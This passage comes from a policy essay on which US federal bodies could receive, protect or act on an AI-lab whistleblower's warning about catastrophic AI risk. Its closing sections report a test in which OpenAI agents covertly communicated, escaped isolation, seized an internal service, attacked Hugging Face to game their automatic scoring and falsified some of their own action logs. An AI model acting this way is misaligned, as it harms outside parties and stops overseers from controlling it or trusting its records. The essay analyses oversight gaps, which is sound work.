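Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick demanding the legal basis for the controls. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hindering defensive work. Dean Ball, who was the main author of the administration's own AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

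Officials first told WIRED that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass its safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. The eventual terms were milder, and on 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

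By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to look for and report security risks, coordinate with the government on future releases, and disclose malicious use of the two models. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations at the White House's request, without the administration needing to send a letter.

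#### What an old statute could and could not do

Federal agencies have some power to act against dangerous AI even without an AI statute, and the government stopped a frontier model within days of a warning. But BIS could do so only by treating the danger as a matter of foreign access. The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but they lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept its American customers.

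This limit matters most for dangers that only employees can see. Suppose the model that could attack a hospital chain runs only inside the company. BIS might be able to block foreign staff from accessing it, but American staff could keep training and running it.

The letter also went through little review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had to approve it, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. It is unclear whether the researchers had reached that view before the letter went out.

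Kessler also said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the June order's framework. The framework is voluntary, but BIS's power to shut off a company's main product puts pressure on companies to join.

The source of the warning may be the most telling detail for a whistleblower. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest business partners, and its chief executive could reportedly speak to a cabinet secretary. Kessler would not confirm that report and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". An engineer with the same finding could send it to BIS, although the export-control statute would not protect her job. BIS takes tips about export violations and can investigate them with subpoenas and inspections. Her tip would fit best if it concerned foreign access, such as a foreign group's theft of a model's weights.

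### CISA, the NSA, the Energy Department and the FBI

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. Anyone can report a software flaw to it. If the engineer knew which weakness the model would exploit, CISA could warn the hospitals and help them fix it, which might do more good than fining the developer.

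CISA has little power over AI developers. Its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, and it can issue subpoenas only for narrow purposes, such as identifying who owns a vulnerable device on the internet. According to CyberScoop, a House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let CISA order developers to install a way to shut their systems down. CISA also contributes to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July under the June order. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs to software flaws that AI models find, and was not set up to take reports about dangerous models.

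The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects military and classified systems. Under the June order it decides which models count as covered, but the label creates no legal duty. It could use an insider's report to improve its classified tests, but it has no power to inspect a developer or subpoena its records. Whistleblower law for the intelligence agencies protects their own staff and contractors, which leaves out most people at an AI company. The defence bill that the House passed in July would create an AI incident reporting programme with whistleblower protections, but the programme would be within the Pentagon.

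The Energy Department has a stronger power over a much narrower subject, the design of nuclear weapons. It runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 a weapon design is secret even if a private person works it out without government documents. The government can ask a court to stop someone from revealing a design, as it did in 1979 when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

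If an engineer reported that a model was producing workable bomb designs, the department could ask the US attorney general to seek a similar order against the developer. Nobody has tested how the Act applies to a model's output. The Act would not help with a pathogen, a cyberattack or a model that evades control.

The department also protects its contractors' employees when they report a substantial danger to public safety, and it can order a contractor to reinstate them. This could cover a scientist who tests a frontier model at a national laboratory, but it would not normally cover an engineer at the company that built the model.

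The FBI is a good place to report a possible crime. Its agents can interview witnesses and carry out searches with a warrant, and prosecutors can subpoena documents through a grand jury. Federal law already forbids developing biological weapons and breaking into computers. The June order directed the US attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI for hacking.

However, most of these crimes require intent. The main federal hacking law punishes people who access a computer intentionally, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems without being told to. The FBI also cannot order a developer to change a model or stop training it.

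An employer who deliberately retaliates against someone for giving the FBI truthful information about a possible federal crime can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison. The whistleblower cannot use that law to get their job back, however. Federal trade secrets law also protects people who confidentially give documents to a government official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither law clearly protects an engineer who reports that their employer has built something dangerous but legal.

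### The White House Accord

By September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the tests they were meant to stay in. The administration responded with a voluntary pact. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

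1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

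Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Accord creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open the option of making the measures law later. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start".

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committee is less firm. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have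 it meet by the end of January.

CNA also reports that the task force and the companies discussed recent AI discoveries in cryptography at the same meeting. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply.

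None of the four layers gives employees a route to the government, and information goes no further than the board. SB 53 does not clearly protect disclosures to the outside auditor, so an engineer might be safer telling her manager.

The task force might eventually recommend a better route. Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It coordinates existing agencies, and Congress has given it no powers of its own. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that it has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Part of its job is to examine the existing ways of reporting AI breaches,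 hacks and other incidents.

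## Federal enforcers of general law, and Congress

An engineer can also take her warning to federal bodies that have no AI mandate, if the danger overlaps with a law they already enforce. In 2022, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, similarly reported weak security that he thought endangered the company's users. He could complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department because he also alleged that Twitter had misled investors and regulators about it. Congress received the complaint too, and he testified before a Senate committee three weeks after the press published the complaint.

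An AI engineer would usually need to find a similar gap between what she knows and what her company has told people. Take the model that could attack a hospital chain:

| What else the engineer knows | Who could act | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The company falsely told investors it had tested for such attacks | SEC | Misleading investors |
| The company falsely told customers the same thing | FTC | Deceptive business practices |
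| The company falsely promised the tests to a federal agency that bought the model | Justice Department | False claims for government money |
| Managers knew the model was breaking into computers and kept it running | Justice Department | Possibly computer crime |
| The company told nobody anything | Congress, by investigating | No violation needed |

### The SEC and misleading statements

Securities law bans false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. The ban also applies to private companies when they sell shares, so OpenAI could violate it without being publicly traded. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. SEC officials in New York then asked some senior people at the company to preserve documents, according to a press report republished by the American Bankruptcy Institute. One person familiar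 with the investigation said the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading.

The SEC has less power over companies that say nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence violates the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A developer that promotes its safety testing therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that never mentions it.

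The SEC also pays for tips. If a tip leads to sanctions above $1 million, the whistleblower gets 10–30% of the money collected. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied this programme and three others in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). It reports that SEC awards totalled more than $2.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, with 47 people receiving one that year. Two individuals sent over 14,000 tips that year, more than half of all the SEC received, so an AI engineer's tip would compete with those of fewer people than the annual total suggests.

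### Rule 21F-17 and OpenAI's agreements

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. An agreement can violate the rule even if it hasn't stopped anyone from reporting. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee whom the form had stopped. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards.

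By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reports and only five over retaliation, according to GAO. The largest penalty was $18 million, against J.P. Morgan Securities.

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking him to investigate OpenAI under this rule. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a congressional source, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. The whistleblowers had already given the SEC copies of OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI:

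- banned disparagement of the company with no exception for reports to the SEC
- required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- made them keep the agreements themselves secret
- made them waive any whistleblower reward, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) also reported.

By then, OpenAI had released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. The lawyers still wanted the SEC to act, and pointed out that it had punished KBR even though KBR agreed to fix its form.

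The letter did get the attention of Senator Grassley, the top Republican on the Senate Budget Committee. On 1 August, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether the company had changed its agreements, how often employees had asked permission to speak to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He set a deadline of 15 August.

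The SEC has announced no penalty or other outcome. It keeps its investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint or never pursued it.

Even a victory would have had a limited effect on safety warnings, because Rule 21F-17 covers communication with the SEC about securities law. A clause that stopped an engineer from telling the Commerce Department's AI testing centre about a pathogen risk would violate the rule only if it also discouraged her from going to the SEC. In practice most broad clauses would do both, so the rule is more useful than its scope suggests.

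### What the GAO found about non-disclosure agreements

For the same March 2026 report, GAO interviewed officials at the SEC, the FTC, the IRS and OSHA, which handles many retaliation complaints. It also interviewed specialists at six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that broad or unclear non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) discourage people from reporting. Courts would probably not enforce such agreements against someone who reports to the government, but employees often don't know that and may have to pay a lawyer to find out what they are allowed to say.

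GAO chose the organisations for their experience and did not survey employees, so its report cannot show how many warnings NDAs prevent. But FTC officials said that in their investigations, some people refused to talk to the agency, or told it less, because of an NDA. They said others notified their employer before talking, as some NDAs require, which let the employer prepare its answers.

Of the four agencies, only the SEC acts directly against restrictive NDAs. The FTC has warned that clauses blocking its investigations are unenforceable. OSHA will not close a retaliation case if the settlement would stop the worker from talking to the government.

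### Two laws against retaliation

Two federal laws protect people who report securities violations, and an engineer who follows one law's procedure could easily lose the other's protection.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers | Public companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Public and private companies |
| Reports about what | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, other fraud against shareholders | Possible violations of securities law |
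| Reports to whom | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | The SEC, in writing |
| Where to complain | OSHA, within 180 days | Federal court, usually within six years |
| Lost pay | Back pay with interest | Double back pay with interest |

The row on recipients comes from *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. An engineer at a private developer who reported suspected fraud only to her manager and then lost her job would have the same problem. She would be safer writing to the SEC first, even if she would rather give her manager a chance to fix things.

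Section 806 protects internal reports, but mainly at public companies. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2018) tells investigators to look for a company's annual reports in the SEC's public database, and an employee can do the same.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended section 806 to employees of a public company's contractors. The case involved private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public but had no employees, so a narrower reading would have protected almost nobody who could see fraud in them. The Labor Department had earlier read the law narrowly. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress closed the subsidiary gap in 2010.

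OpenAI is private, but an employee there might be able to use *Lawson* by arguing that OpenAI is a contractor for Microsoft, if her report concerned fraud in the work OpenAI does for Microsoft. Several lower courts have refused to extend *Lawson* further, because it would then cover nearly any firm with one publicly traded customer.

Most workers who succeed with OSHA do so by settling. GAO counts 891 cases in fiscal 2023 with a positive outcome for the worker, across all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforces. Of these, 868 settled, and in the other 23 OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated.

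### What changed when Anthropic went public

According to OSHA, section 806 covers companies that have registered their securities under the Securities Exchange Act or must file regular reports with the SEC. Publishing its prospectus on 26 October 2026 therefore did not alone bring Anthropic's staff under the section. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day.

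Researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI already worked for public companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, held the record for the largest stock market debut until Anthropic broke it, according to Revell (2026), *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. OpenAI may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

An Anthropic engineer who reports suspected fraud to her supervisor now has federal protection, and she can compare what she sees at work with the company's long public IPO prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also states that Anthropic's models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques and that the company's ability to measure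 their alignment "may decline". It warns that models could resist shutdown or gain access to other companies' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

A company's filing can mislead investors if it describes something as only a possibility when an internal model has already done it. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning about privacy failures in general terms when it allegedly already knew of a serious one. If the engineer reasonably believes a filing is misleading in this way, section 806 should protect her report even if she turns out to be wrong.

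But the more a company warns investors, the harder it is to claim that it misled them. Anthropic's investors bought their shares after reading that its technology might threaten humanity, so the existence of another dangerous model might not count as new information.

Another problem is that a loss at SB 53's $1 billion threshold would be less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's value, which was about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Investors might still care a great deal because of the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow, but the engineer would have to explain the danger in those terms.

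In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was downplaying the danger of AI "quite a lot". Securities law does not require a second kind of prospectus about the risks to people other than investors, but Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs one.

### The Federal Trade Commission

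The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to almost every company. In November 2024 it settled with Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-powered security scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners detected weapons. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. A developer that told customers its model could not help with cyberattacks, when its own tests showed otherwise, could face a similar case.

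SB 53 indirectly gives the FTC more grounds to act, because a large developer that secretly ignores the safety framework it must publish may be deceiving its customers. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* reports that a House bill would have the FTC set rules for what more developers must publish about their foundation models, including how the models handle questions about biological and nuclear weapons.

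Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business before it suspects a violation. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could use the same power to ask frontier developers about dangerous capabilities, and an insider could tell it which questions to ask.

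The FTC's remedies are weaker because it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order. The order may be more useful than a fine, since it typically lasts 20 years and can require outside audits.

The ban on unfair practices might reach further than the ban on deception. It covers conduct likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. A model that attacks hospitals could fit that description, but if the FTC used the ban to stop a company from training a frontier model, it would face a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

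The engineer's biggest problem is that the FTC cannot protect her. It accepts anonymous and confidential reports, but GAO found that it has no authority to protect whistleblowers from retaliation or pay them. Reporting to the FTC does not by itself give OSHA authority to investigate a worker's firing. If the engineer's evidence also suggests that the company misled investors, she would do better to send it to the SEC as well.

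### The Justice Department

A whistleblower could help prosecutors prove intent when an AI agent has broken into other systems without being instructed to. If an engineer told her managers in writing that an agent was entering other companies' computers, and they kept it running, prosecutors could use her memo to show what the managers knew and argue that the later break-ins were not accidental. This would help only after the agent had started breaking in, and prosecutors would still have to show that the managers' decision met the hacking law's definition of intent.

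The False Claims Act is more promising if the developer sells to the government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf. The court keeps the case secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over, and the whistleblower receives 15–30% of any recovery. If her employer retaliates, she can sue to get her job back with double back pay.

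In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with cybersecurity weaknesses while misrepresenting their security. The government argued that Illumina's claims to the agencies were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. A former Illumina manager had brought the case and received $1.9 million of the settlement. An AI developer that promised an agency certain safety tests and knowingly skipped them could face the same kind of case before its model hurt anyone.

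However, the promise has to matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew about the missing tests and kept paying, the case would be weak. Even tripled, the damages could also be too small to deter anyone, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 in August 2025. The separate penalties are larger, at thousands of dollars per claim.

### Staff of government contractors

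Federal contractor law, unlike the False Claims Act and the two securities laws, does not require a suspected fraud or other violation. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4712, which Congress passed in 2013, employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A similar law, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, covers contractors for the Pentagon and NASA. Neither law covers work for the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules.

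The engineer could report to Congress, GAO, the Justice Department, the official who manages the contract, or a manager at her company whose job includes investigating misconduct. She could also go to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. If her employer retaliated, she would have three years to complain to the inspector general, who would normally have 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency could then order the company to reinstate her. If the agency refused or took too long, she could sue.

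#### Does the danger have to involve the contract?

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to the Agriculture Department, and one of the developer's engineers discovers that a different model, used only inside the company, could attack hospitals. The wording of § 4712 suggests she would be protected if she reported this, because it ties mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority and lawbreaking to a federal contract, a grant or federal money, but puts no such condition on danger. The Pentagon's version separates danger more clearly by putting it in its own paragraph.

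The literal reading, which requires no link between the danger and the contract, seems better because Congress clearly knew how to require one and left it out here. A company would reply that Congress wrote a law about government contracting and did not mean to cover everything a contractor does. The Agriculture Department's inspector general would also seem an odd person to investigate a firing over an unrelated model. An engineer would therefore be safer connecting the danger to the government's work if she can, for example by showing that the agency's chatbot shares the dangerous model's weights.

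She would also have to show that the danger was "substantial and specific". When courts apply the same words to government employees, they consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Test logs of a model breaking into a copy of a hospital's network would probably be specific enough, but a well-argued fear about next year's model might not be. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for a government-run AI project, suggests a looser test, under which a worker would need only a reasonable belief that her disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

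#### Which developers are contractors?

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These contracts would bring the companies' employees under the law. A voluntary testing agreement with the Commerce Department's AI centre probably would not, because it is neither a purchase nor a grant.

Employees can lose this protection quickly, as Anthropic's case shows. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reports. If Anthropic ends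 up with no federal contracts, subcontracts or grants, its engineers will lose the right to report a danger under these laws, even though its models will be no safer than before.

Contractor law also does little to reduce the danger itself. An inspector general can subpoena a contractor's documents, and an agency can cancel or refuse to renew a contract, but neither can make the company stop running a model that the government never bought.

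### Congress

A congressional committee can investigate anything on which Congress could legislate, including dangerous AI, even if no one has broken a law. It can hold hearings and subpoena documents and witnesses, and lying to it is a crime. If it received the engineer's test logs, it could question the company's chief executive about them in public, pass them to an agency or write a bill.

A congressional committee cannot order a company to change or switch off a model. If a company defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Individual members have even less power. When Grassley wrote to Altman in 2024, his party was in the minority, so he could ask for records but could not normally compel OpenAI to provide them.

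The engineer would also lose control of what she handed over. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings, so a senator could read her documents aloud at a hearing. Since 2019, the House has had a nonpartisan Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. According to GAO, the office advises the House on how to work with whistleblowers, but a member who wants publicity can ignore its advice.

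No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report to Congress. Section 806 covers reports to any member or committee, but only about fraud or violations of SEC rules. The contractor laws cover reports to Congress about dangers, but only from staff of companies with government work. An engineer at a private developer with no federal contracts who told a senator about a dangerous but legal model would have to rely on state law. California's SB 53 does not specify whether Congress counts as "a federal authority". The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act names members and committees of Congress as recipients, as Gitau and colleagues note.

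## Whether any federal agency has jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk

LawAI states that "no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks." This may look wrong, because many federal bodies can do something about a dangerous model. LawAI made the statement in half a sentence of a summary, without reviewing each agency. The statement also seems to date from early 2026, before the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. It may still be right, but it needs a supporting argument.

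### The argument in four steps

1. A federal agency can act only if a statute gives it the power.
2. No federal statute gives an agency power over catastrophic AI risk as such.
3. The statutes that agencies already enforce apply to such a risk only if something else is also present, such as an export, a lie to investors, a government contract or a crime.
4. So if a worker reports a danger and nothing else, no federal body has to act on the report.

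Step 1 is settled law. A single statute could refute step 2, but people who have looked recently have not found one. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, says that no federal rule requires companies to report on their internal models or on incidents. In November 2026, the Slovenian newspaper Delo likewise reported in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to change this had stalled. On 1 December, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* still listed whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting among the things Congress might pass. An agency in charge of a danger would normally be able to require reports about it, so the lack of a reporting duty suggests,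 but does not prove, that no agency has jurisdiction.

Step 3 has two partial exceptions. Contractor law protects some workers who report a danger that breaks no law, and Congress can investigate such a danger. Neither exception gives an agency authority over the model.

Step 4 is too strong if "has to act" means a legal obligation, because agencies with clear jurisdiction can usually decline to use it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Similarly, a nuclear worker cannot normally force the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut a reactor, but the Commission's job includes assessing her allegation, and it can inspect the plant if it believes her.

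No federal agency is both responsible for assessing a report that alleges only danger and able to make the company respond if the report is true.

### Four disclosures

The conclusion is easier to test on particular reports. The table covers federal powers only and leaves out what state law might add.

| What the engineer reports | Who can receive it | Who can protect her | Who can investigate | Who can order a remedy |
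|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model used only inside the company may evade control, but the company has broken no law | CAISI and the NSA, informally | An agency, if her employer is its contractor | Congress | Nobody, except BIS over foreign access |
| The company misstated its test results while raising money | SEC | A federal court, or the Labor Department at a public company | SEC | SEC and the courts, about the statement |
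| The company guards its model weights poorly against a foreign state | FBI, BIS and CISA | An agency, if her employer is its contractor | FBI or BIS, if there are signs of theft or an illegal export | Nobody before a theft, except BIS over foreign access |
| A model under test may break into outsiders' systems | FBI, CISA and CAISI | An agency, if her employer is its contractor and the danger is specific enough | FBI, if there are signs of a crime | Nobody before a break-in, except BIS over foreign access |

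The misstated test results are the only case in which an agency comes close to having all four powers, and even there the remedy addresses what the company said. The company could satisfy the SEC by telling investors that its model had failed the tests, and it could keep running the model.

The internal model is the clearest example of danger without a legal violation. The government has at least described the problem, in ten voluntary practices that CAISI, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 for companies that train and test very capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they centre on "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. The agencies ask companies to share details of these incidents, and of near-misses, with CAISI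 and the NSA.

That fits the engineer's report very well, but the agencies are asking her employer. If the employer declined, she would be giving the government information that the company was legally free to withhold.

If an engineer reported that a company was guarding its model weights poorly, several agencies would want to know, but none could do much in time. Weak security is generally not a crime, and if a foreign state stole the weights, the company would be the victim. The FBI could investigate the thieves and warn the company, although the engineer has presumably already tried to warn it. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American developers. He suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

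The last disclosure no longer needs an invented example.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, each supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seemed to be learning how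 the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

Covino and colleagues call this the first known case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish.

Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI was notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

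Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a shared message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
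- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found.
- **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. The Financial Times reported, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that the company had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hack. Some people inside the company could therefore see the danger, but those who could have stopped the tests either did not know about it or did not think it serious enough.

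### Whom could an employee have warned?

Suppose an OpenAI engineer saw the alert on 27 June, disagreed with the decision to continue, and feared that the agents would attack someone outside the company. She would have had ten days before the tests resumed.

CISA was probably her most useful federal contact. It could have alerted the maker of the vulnerable software, which did not hear from OpenAI until 6 July. If she had also known that agents had tried to use Hugging Face in May, CISA could have told Hugging Face to look for stolen credentials. CAISI could have asked OpenAI about the tests, but OpenAI could have declined to answer. The FBI could have opened a file, but would have struggled to find a crime to investigate. None of these agencies could have ordered OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

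Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the break-in coming and warned a government body.

The break-in was too small for California's SB 53. There are no reports that it hurt anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, and Covino and colleagues think it probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. The engineer might still have qualified if her job made her a covered employee and she reasonably believed that the agents could do the same thing to a hospital chain, but she would have had to predict something much worse than what happened.

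SB 53 does count one kind of incident that requires no harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified entries. But these were small tests, and Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Lawyers could argue about whether tricking an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer. In any case, METR's evidence comes from July, after the engineer would have had to speak up.

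Federal contractor law might have helped the engineer, since OpenAI had a Pentagon contract. But she would have needed to show a specific danger to public health or safety, and a break-in at a website for sharing AI models does not clearly qualify. She also could not have confidently named the victim in June.

She might have been better protected if she had reported a smaller incident from late May rather than the attack she feared in July. In the May incident, agents found other people's Hugging Face credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Still, an employee who knew about it might reasonably have believed that it violated federal hacking law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report suspected violations to a government agency.

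If she had gone to METR or another outside evaluator, she would probably have had no protection. Koch and his co-authors say that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers in the disputed OpenAI firings, had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the break-in.

#### What the government did afterwards

The federal response also depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to share. The White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. Koch and his co-authors say that when members of Congress later asked OpenAI about other incidents, it refused to tell them.

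State governments were more forceful. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation after joining a group of states that had demanded answers from OpenAI. California sued in November.

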